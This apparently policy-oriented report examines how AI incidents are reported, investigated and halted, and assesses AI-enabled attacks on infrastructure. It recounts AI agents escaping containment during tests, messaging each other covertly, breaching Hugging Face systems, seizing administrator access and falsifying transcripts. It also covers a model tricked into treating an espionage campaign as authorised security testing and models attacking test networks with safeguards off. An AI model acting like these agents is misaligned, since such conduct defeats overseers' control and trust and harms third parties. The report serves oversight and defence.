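Employees are often the only people who could reveal an incident that has no outside victim. Suppose 20 employees know about one, and each has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With the invented numbers used earlier, a company would report once the chance of discovery passed 44%. The real figure would probably be lower than 46%, because colleagues who share a manager and hold stock in the same company do not decide independently. Even so, a small change in each person's willingness to speak can alter what the company does.

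SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices an escape. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is hard to meet because the law sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. A company might have no duty to report a breakout like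 the one at Hugging Face, and the statute would then give little protection to an employee who revealed it.

Companies worry that broader whistleblower protection would encourage staff to leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Protecting only disclosures to officials, as California does, addresses most of that concern. The legislature could keep that limit while extending protection to contractors and all employees, and to reports of any uninstructed AI action that reaches a third party.

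## Investigating reports and acting on them

The authority that receives an incident report has to judge how serious the event is, collect evidence, warn others who may have the same problem, find the cause and make sure the company fixes it. In US civil nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do nearly all of this, and it can also order a reactor to shut down. For AI, several bodies each hold some of these powers, and no body holds the rest.

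### From a report to a published finding

The authority first sorts new reports by urgency. It has to find any in which the agent is still running, or in which other companies may have the same weakness, and deal with those the same day. It then asks for evidence, such as logs and transcripts, and passes the worst cases to people with more power or expertise. It should warn others before the investigation ends, because a full account can take months. Once investigators know the cause, the company proposes a corrective plan, somebody checks that the plan worked, and the authority publishes what others can learn.

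The table shows who can take each step today. The EU column applies only to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Step | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Voluntary channels only |
| Demand for evidence | AI Office can require documents and access to the model | Attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit; SB 53 gives the emergency office no express power | FTC, in a consumer-protection case |
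| Escalation | Scientific panel can issue a formal alert; Commission can open proceedings | Emergency office can pass a report to the governor, legislature or federal government | Super Intelligence Force can convene agencies but cannot compel companies |
| Warning to others | No express duty to warn other developers | No express duty | CISA can warn infrastructure operators |
| Finding the cause | AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | Nobody has this duty | Nobody has this duty; the FTC looks for lawbreaking |
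| Corrective plan | Commission can request measures and fine a company that refuses | Attorney general, through a court order or settlement | FTC, through a court order or settlement |
| Check on the fix | AI Office, through new requests or tests | Only under an order or settlement | Only under an order or settlement |
| Publication | No duty to publish the cause of each incident | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No duty |

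The lack of a duty to warn may be the most urgent gap. In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw in code customarily tells the maker privately. OpenAI followed this custom on 6 July, when it notified the maker of a program its agents had exploited. No comparable custom covers model behaviour. If a developer discovers that agents in separate tests have started working together, no authority in the table has to warn its rivals, which may be running similar tests on similar models.

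### What OpenAI found in its own records

The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe several chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the alarm to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop the run.

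Heavy activity by the agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. This contradicts Wheatley's account, in which OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face got in touch.

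The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the agents' messages, although an internal team had seen some of them in May. OpenAI's plan of action covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company also quarantined the weights of the main model involved and delayed some training runs. These are sensible steps, and OpenAI was unusually frank about the missed signals, but it chose what to examine. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but no investigator independent of the company has confirmed its account as a whole.

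### What the outside investigators could not determine

OpenAI let in three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

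From this they established that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, on a small scale. An authority relying only on transcripts would need to know about such falsification.

OpenAI set the investigation's date range, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, according to the Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). On 19 July, after that period, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. noze's *The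 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that no one has independently investigated this episode.

The findings have two further limits. METR could not run the internal research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR also had too little time to read all the material, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR wrote that it could not rule out that this model had lied in some of its analysis.

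OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the small team and narrow scope. One called for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes.

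The investigation was still far better than a company report alone. It showed in detail what the agents did and how they justified it, but not how training had produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events to find that out. A company can refuse any of these while cooperation is voluntary.

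### The European inquiry

The EU is the only authority in the table that can demand most of this. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require documents, evaluate frontier models and request access to them. An implementing act in force since 10 August sets out how companies must provide access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it opens and closes cases that may end in a fine, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

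Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model or refusing a corrective measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the EU's panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control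 incidents, the European Commission reported.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

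The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which covers research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an agent's unplanned escape from a laboratory hardly fits that definition.

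Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be stronger for a model already on sale, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face case. Nearly all the rest came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, for which the exemption is strongest. The Commission could therefore lose on most of the case even if it won on GPT-5.6 Sol.

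Staffing may limit investigations as much as the law does. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit with those powers has 36 people. They have to supervise every leading developer, and one incident produced more transcripts than three specialists could read.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief from September uses the Hugging Face case to argue that existing regimes do not ensure that anyone reports, investigates or learns from such incidents. GovAI recommends that policymakers:

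1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports;
7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

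The METR investigation supports the third recommendation but also shows that, for an investigator to be independent, the law would have to require somebody other than the company to set the scope, guarantee access and decide the final text. Cost is a reason to keep the threshold for investigation high. At $400,000 in computing credits per case, investigating all 80 incidents in California's lawsuit would cost $32 million, excluding salaries. Most would cost much less than the Hugging Face case, but an authority would still have to choose perhaps the worst five or ten a year.

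The events of early July are a good reason to check fixes. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, restarted the evaluations and lost containment again within about a day. An inspector who only confirmed that engineers had installed the fixes would have approved the restart. To justify the delay, a check has to repeat the conditions of the original failure and let a capable model try again, which requires staff or contractors who can run such a test.

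Sharing lessons is comparatively easy, and OpenAI did it voluntarily in its published reports and at the Black Hat security conference. Companies will still want to keep some details from competitors. OpenAI, for example, limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, on intellectual property grounds. But an authority could send other developers a short technical warning within days, long before it publishes an edited account. The EU does not currently require developers to share lessons routinely, so a company can choose to tell its rivals nothing.

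### An accident board or a regulator

The main choice in deciding who investigates AI incidents is between a board that only looks for causes and a regulator that can also punish. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed an independent AI incident investigation agency in 2024. The obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can subpoena evidence but cannot fine anyone or write rules. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers have less to fear from answering its questions. Its weakness is that its recommendations are not binding, although the Department of Transportation must reply to them within 90 days.

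A regulator can act on what it finds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect a plant, order changes, fine the owner and keep the reactor shut until the work is done. The EU has chosen a similar approach for AI, with the European Commission both investigating and fining companies. But companies will answer a regulator's questions through their lawyers, and a regulator may be slow to find that its own rules or inspectors contributed to an accident.

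The United States has already tried a board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate, but it still produced a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecoms networks. Because the department's head could dismiss all the members at once, the board lacked the NTSB's independence.

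A small statutory board with subpoena power seems the better first step for AI, because nobody yet knows enough about control incidents to write good detailed rules. A regulator should have to respond publicly to each of the board's recommendations by a deadline, and should keep its own powers to collect evidence and punish. One possible vehicle for this is the FRONTIER Act, a federal oversight bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

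### Turning many reports into knowledge

Investigating single cases will not show whether a type of incident is becoming more common. Suppose an agency normally receives two reports a month of agents using passwords they were not given, and one month it receives six. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of six or more is about 1.7%, so the cluster deserves attention. But an agency that tracks 50 such categories would see nearly one false alarm a month on average. And if companies now run three times as many agents, the agency should expect six reports.

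Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods that health agencies use when case counts are incomplete. They correct incident counts for late reporting, divide by a measure of how much people use the technology, and allow for surges in media attention. They then place each type of incident in one of six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred;
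- rare;
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
- persistently common, without effective controls;
- persistently common, but with controls that reduce the harm;
- rare because controls work.

Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting.

Abraham and colleagues tested the approach on self-driving cars, using 75 incidents and 565 media reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incident. They could compare the results with California's mandatory collision reports and with the number of miles driven. The pattern alternated between phases of crisis and recovery, but the statistical model could not identify the phases reliably from the media-based data. They concluded that a panel of experts should identify the phases, with the statistics as an aid.

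The second case, deepfake fraud, showed a single lasting shift instead of a cycle. This finding rests on weaker data, because no one counts deepfakes the way California counts miles. The usage estimate is based on the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Incident counts need a denominator. For AI agents, it could be the number of tasks or hours run, broken down by the agents' level of access. None of the reporting laws described earlier requires developers to supply this figure, though doing so would take them little effort.

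Agencies also need common categories for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its records. Different schemes can be useful, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm. A bigger problem is the lack of agreement on where one incident ends and another begins. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, as several intrusions or as the acts of 700 agents. Trend lines mean little until every agency counts incidents the same way.

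### Few countries have a working system

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 comparison of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents and exchanging information across borders. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

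The study used public information up to 31 August, so it missed the US agencies' October practices. It combines reporting channels and near-miss sharing in one indicator, so readers cannot tell which countries have reporting channels but no near-miss sharing. It also assesses what countries have set up, so an office with a reporting form may score well without having handled any reports. A better test would be a published record of how many reports an authority received, how quickly it acted and how many fixes it checked. California's first annual summary could include these figures, but the law does not require all of them.

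### Who could order a halt

The Future Society's warning that "reporting is not response" applies most directly to incidents still under way. On 27 June, the people who could have stopped the OpenAI evaluation were the company's on-call staff, who saw no need to. If a government official had known about it and disagreed, it is unclear what they could have done.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers suit a product on the market better than an experiment inside a laboratory, and the procedure is not designed to work within hours.

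In the United States, no federal statute expressly allows an agency to halt a training run or an internal test. The FTC or a state attorney general could ask a court for an emergency order, but would have to show a probable breach of existing law. CISA's binding orders apply only to civilian federal agencies. The President has wide emergency powers, but Congress wrote them for other dangers. The main economic emergency law targets foreign threats, and a 1934 act allows the government to close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. An American developer would likely sue immediately if the government used either law against it.

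The Future Society notes that governments have emergency plans for cyberattacks on infrastructure but almost nothing equivalent for AI, although the White House's AI Action Plan called for federal incident response frameworks. The cyber plans are a poor fit for AI incidents. A 2016 presidential directive assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker and Homeland Security to help the victim, but when an AI agent acts alone, there is no attacker to pursue, and the company that caused the incident also knows best how to stop it.

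A usable plan would name the official who takes the first call, the technical team that advises, and the person who decides. It would list contacts at each developer and the large cloud companies, which could cut off an agent's computers if the developer could not. Officials and companies would need to rehearse the plan, including at night and with false information.

Officials could use a power to halt a model or test too readily, or for political ends. Congress could require evidence that an agent is outside its operator's control, limit each order to a named model or test, and have the order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. Stopping an internal test delays the developer and costs it money. Shutting down a model that hospitals and utilities already use could itself endanger people, so such an order would need a higher threshold and a list of services to keep running or move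 to manual control before the shutdown.

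## Judging how far AI enables attacks on infrastructure

An order to halt a model can stop an agent that has escaped its developer's control. It does little against somebody who deliberately points a model at a power company, so operators need defences, and whoever pays for them needs an estimate of the threat. One way to write the expected loss in a year is

*N* × *s* × *L*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed and *L* is the average damage from a success. Controlled tests provide evidence about *s*, observed attacks mostly provide evidence about *N*, and *L* depends on the sector. Any one of them can mislead. A model may break into every test network without anyone ever using it against a waterworks, and a count of past attacks mostly reflects older models.

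### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses. A model starts with some access and has to reach a goal without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

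AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Earlier ranges had a weak path planted for models to find, and this one had none. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

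| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April.

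The conditions favoured the models, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The error may matter least, since criminals often buy or steal their initial access to a network anyway.

Because the safeguards were off, the result describes what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights, not for an ordinary customer. But safeguards can fail. Hu Dingkun (2026), writing in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, says the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and used the models to plan attacks on cities and power infrastructure. A plan for an attack is still far from a working intrusion.

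The biggest gap in these tests is the lack of defenders. AISI's ranges have generally had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model had no need to avoid detection. At the median pace of 15.4 hours, a team that isolates an intruder within an hour would stop most attacks. But a small utility whose only IT employee leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday could lose its network by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

Twelve successes in a row also leave the model's true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have such a streak about one time in twenty. All twelve runs were on the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would succeed on a network with a different design.

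The low price matters even if the success rate falls sharply outside the laboratory. At $168 a run, $1 million buys nearly 6,000 runs. If 1% of them worked against defended networks, about 60 would still succeed. The 1% is hypothetical, and the price covers only the use of the model, not gaining initial access or exploiting what the attack obtains.

### Tests on industrial systems

AISI's closest test to an attack on a power station, rather than a company network, is Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved it. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

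In October the consultancy Booz Allen published *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), which reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. They got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. This is the best evidence here that models can now work through unfamiliar industrial systems. But Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and moving equipment in a laboratory is much easier than causing a dangerous failure in a plant where staff are watching the process.

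The security firm Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top, "Elite" category, which suggests where the limits are. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

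### Models that no company can switch off

The University of Toronto's adaptive worm, demonstrated in June, ran on local copies of public models, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. The demonstration showed that such a worm is possible, but it did not show how often criminals will build one or whether it would reach a pump or a breaker.

How dangerous such malware becomes depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. According to AISI's summary of its July findings, recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, a model of similar strength would become available for anyone to download sometime between about March and June 2027.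 That estimate is only a guess for planning purposes, and AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

Open models can be cheap to run. The Decoder reported that a long test on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What attackers have done so far

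The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a few of them.

People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and tricked it into treating the work as legitimate security testing. They also approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude searched the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. That figure measures effort, and the few decisions left to people determined who was attacked and why. Claude also invented some results, including passwords that did not work.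 Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not check much of this. Its account describes the theft of information and does not report that any service was interrupted.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. Here, too, the attacker did not tamper with physical equipment.

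AI-assisted attacks have become more common, at least in Britain. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software patches. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers in several sectors were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers built to let AI agents probe a network. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission.

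The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CISA takes a similar view, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026). In the formula, AI has so far mainly raised *N*. It has probably also raised *s* for organisations that neglect basic security, because a persistent attacker is more likely to find an unprotected entry point.

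Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British infrastructure can be traced to states. The figure does not show how many of the attacks involved AI. These states had skilled hackers long before they had language models, so AI probably helps them most by letting the same staff attack more targets at once.

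### The refrigerators in France

In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controls of about 700 French supermarkets and grocery shops and several public blood banks. They changed the settings to warm the refrigerators, spoiling large quantities of stock, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At least 12 European countries suffered cyberattacks in October and November, and supermarkets in Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Finland and Estonia also reported attacks on their cooling systems. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

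On 12 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, "That was a Chinese model." He said Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails, and spoke of 150 shops. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, objected that he had offered no public technical evidence. *Global Times* has an obvious interest in saying so, but International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) also found that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

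Hu adds that neither the French cybersecurity agency's detailed report nor the notices from its American, German and Swedish counterparts mention a Chinese model. Anyone can check this in the published documents. Citing the trade site SecurityWeek, Hu says most of the targets were discontinued controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. They could no longer receive updates, and their management pages were open to the internet. An NCSC official reportedly said such attacks did not need advanced AI.

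The attackers may still have used a model, for example to find vulnerable devices faster. Until someone publishes evidence, a threat estimate should count the French case as a confirmed attack with physical consequences and an unconfirmed use of AI. This matters for policy because controllers that anyone on the internet could reach would have been just as vulnerable without any Chinese model.

### Whether OT still slows attackers

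Engineers used to take some comfort from how hard operational technology (OT) is to attack. Unlike an office network, which runs software familiar to intruders, a plant may have controllers from a dozen manufacturers, using protocols that few hackers have studied. An intruder also has to know what each pump does to achieve anything by stopping it.

The age of the equipment now probably helps attackers more than it hinders them. A model can read an old manual as easily as a new one, and AI has found widespread flaws in connected devices more quickly and cheaply than people could (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). Operators cannot respond as quickly, because an update can mean stopping the plant. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, adds that operators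 have little time to test changes and must keep old systems working with newer ones.

Isolation is also less common than many managers assume. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). OT and medical devices often shared a segment with ordinary office equipment.

Knowledge of the process still matters when an attacker wants to cause a particular kind of damage. Someone trying to poison a town's water would have to change the chemical dose, get past the limits and alarms, and hope that staff did not notice when they tested the water. Stopping the pumps may be enough to cut off the supply. The French attackers likewise needed to know little more than that food spoils when it gets warm.

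The strongest remaining obstacle is safety systems, separate devices that shut a process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. Some are mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure, and software cannot control them. In 2017 attackers got into the electronic safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but they accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led to their intrusion being discovered. A safety shutdown can prevent an explosion, but it also halts production.

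Attackers can also interrupt a service without touching OT. In 2021 criminals infected the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the US East Coast's fuel, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. A model that can take over a hardened office network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the AISI test, could cause the same kind of outage. The difficulty of attacking OT therefore still hinders anyone who wants to destroy equipment or hurt people, but it offers much less protection against anyone who only wants an outage.

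### How far to trust the evidence

A sceptic can make a good case that the threat is overstated. The most alarming results come from tests in which nobody was defending the system, some run by companies that sell protection against such attacks. The observed attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and none described here is a confirmed case of AI causing physical damage to infrastructure. The French attack caused damage but may not have involved AI.

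The main reason not to rely on this record is the rate of change. Seven months separated the first success on The Last Ones from the Zero Energy tests. AISI also measures a cyber "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections.

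The summer's breakouts somewhat weaken the objection about missing defenders, because the agents got into real companies' live systems. But the agents mostly used basic methods, and none of the companies ran a power grid.

Under-detection is a weaker reply than it seems, because if AI were already causing frequent blackouts, somebody would have recorded them, even without knowing the cause. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the number of AI-enabled attacks is certainly higher than the number confirmed. Access that an attacker has not yet used can also stay hidden. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be ready for a conflict.

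Planners can reasonably assume that in 2027 breaking into a poorly defended office network will be easy, short outages at neglected sites will become more common, and large-scale physical destruction will still require skilled people. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Given the Zero Energy result, operators with old equipment on the open internet should not assume they have until 2028.

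### Which sectors are most at risk

The ranking below applies to the United States and similar countries. Exposure means how easily an attacker with a cheap, capable model could disrupt the service, and consequence means the harm from an outage of several days. The scores, from 1 to 5, are judgements, and multiplying exposure by consequence gives only a rough order.

| Sector | Exposure | Consequence | Product | Main reasons |
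|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 4 | 20 | Many small utilities with few security staff; homes, hospitals and fire services need water within hours |
| Hospitals and blood supply | 4 | 4 | 16 | Medical devices share networks with office computers; delayed treatment can kill |
| Electricity | 3 | 5 | 15 | Large grid companies are better defended; almost every other service needs power |
| Telecommunications | 3 | 4 | 12 | Skilled staff, but a frequent target of state spies; emergency calls depend on it |
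| Food refrigeration | 5 | 2 | 10 | Old controllers reachable from the internet; shoppers can usually go elsewhere |
| Fuel pipelines | 3 | 3 | 9 | An office attack can stop deliveries; stored fuel buys some time |
| Banking and payments | 2 | 4 | 8 | Well-funded defences; a long outage would stop wages and purchases |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 5 | 5 | Strong isolation and independent safety systems; a serious release would be a disaster |

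Water comes first because its smallest utilities have the weakest defences. The Environmental Protection Agency said in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessment and emergency planning. Some had never changed their default passwords. Each small utility serves few people, but an attacker who automates the work can hit dozens at once, as happened to shops in the French case.

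Whether water or electricity ranks higher depends on how a government weighs rare disasters. Most power cuts are local and short, which is a reason to rank water first. But water pumps, hospitals and phone masts all need electricity, and their backup generators run out of fuel. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst case should rank the grid first, even though it is harder to attack.

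## Defending operators against AI-enabled attacks

Water and grid operators need much the same defences, and none of them is new. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), security experts argue that established controls can manage the threat from AI agents. They are probably right about most attacks so far, which exploited lapses in basic security. But many operators still lack these controls, despite having known about them for years. "Our technical debt across the board is overwhelming," CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Technical debt means upgrades and repairs that organisations have put off, and AI gives them less time to do this work.

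### Inventory and internet exposure

An operator first needs a list of its devices, showing the software version on each, what it connects to and who can log in. At a small utility, the list may reveal forgotten devices, such as a modem that a contractor left on a pumping station years ago. A language model can speed up the work by comparing purchase records, network diagrams and traffic logs, and flagging devices that appear in only one of them. Tools used to find devices should monitor network traffic rather than probe the controllers, because some old controllers crash when scanned.

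The list should also mark equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports. According to written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), the vast majority of successful attacks, with or without AI, exploit legacy systems. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

Taking controllers off the public internet is cheap and probably prevents more attacks than any other single step. Engineers who need remote access can use a gateway that requires a login and records each session. An anonymous digest, *Cyber Operations* (2026), summarises a joint federal advisory about an Iran-linked group that had exploited internet-facing Rockwell Automation controllers since March 2026. The group manipulated the displays staff use to monitor the process, and victims suffered disruption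 and financial losses. The digest is a weak source, but Cybersecurity Dive also mentions an Iran-linked campaign against US water utilities. Neither source attributes the attacks to AI.

Obscurity used to give small operators some protection. AI removes most of that protection, because an attacker who can find and probe targets with almost no effort has little reason to skip an operator that serves a town of 2,000 people.

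### Separation and access control

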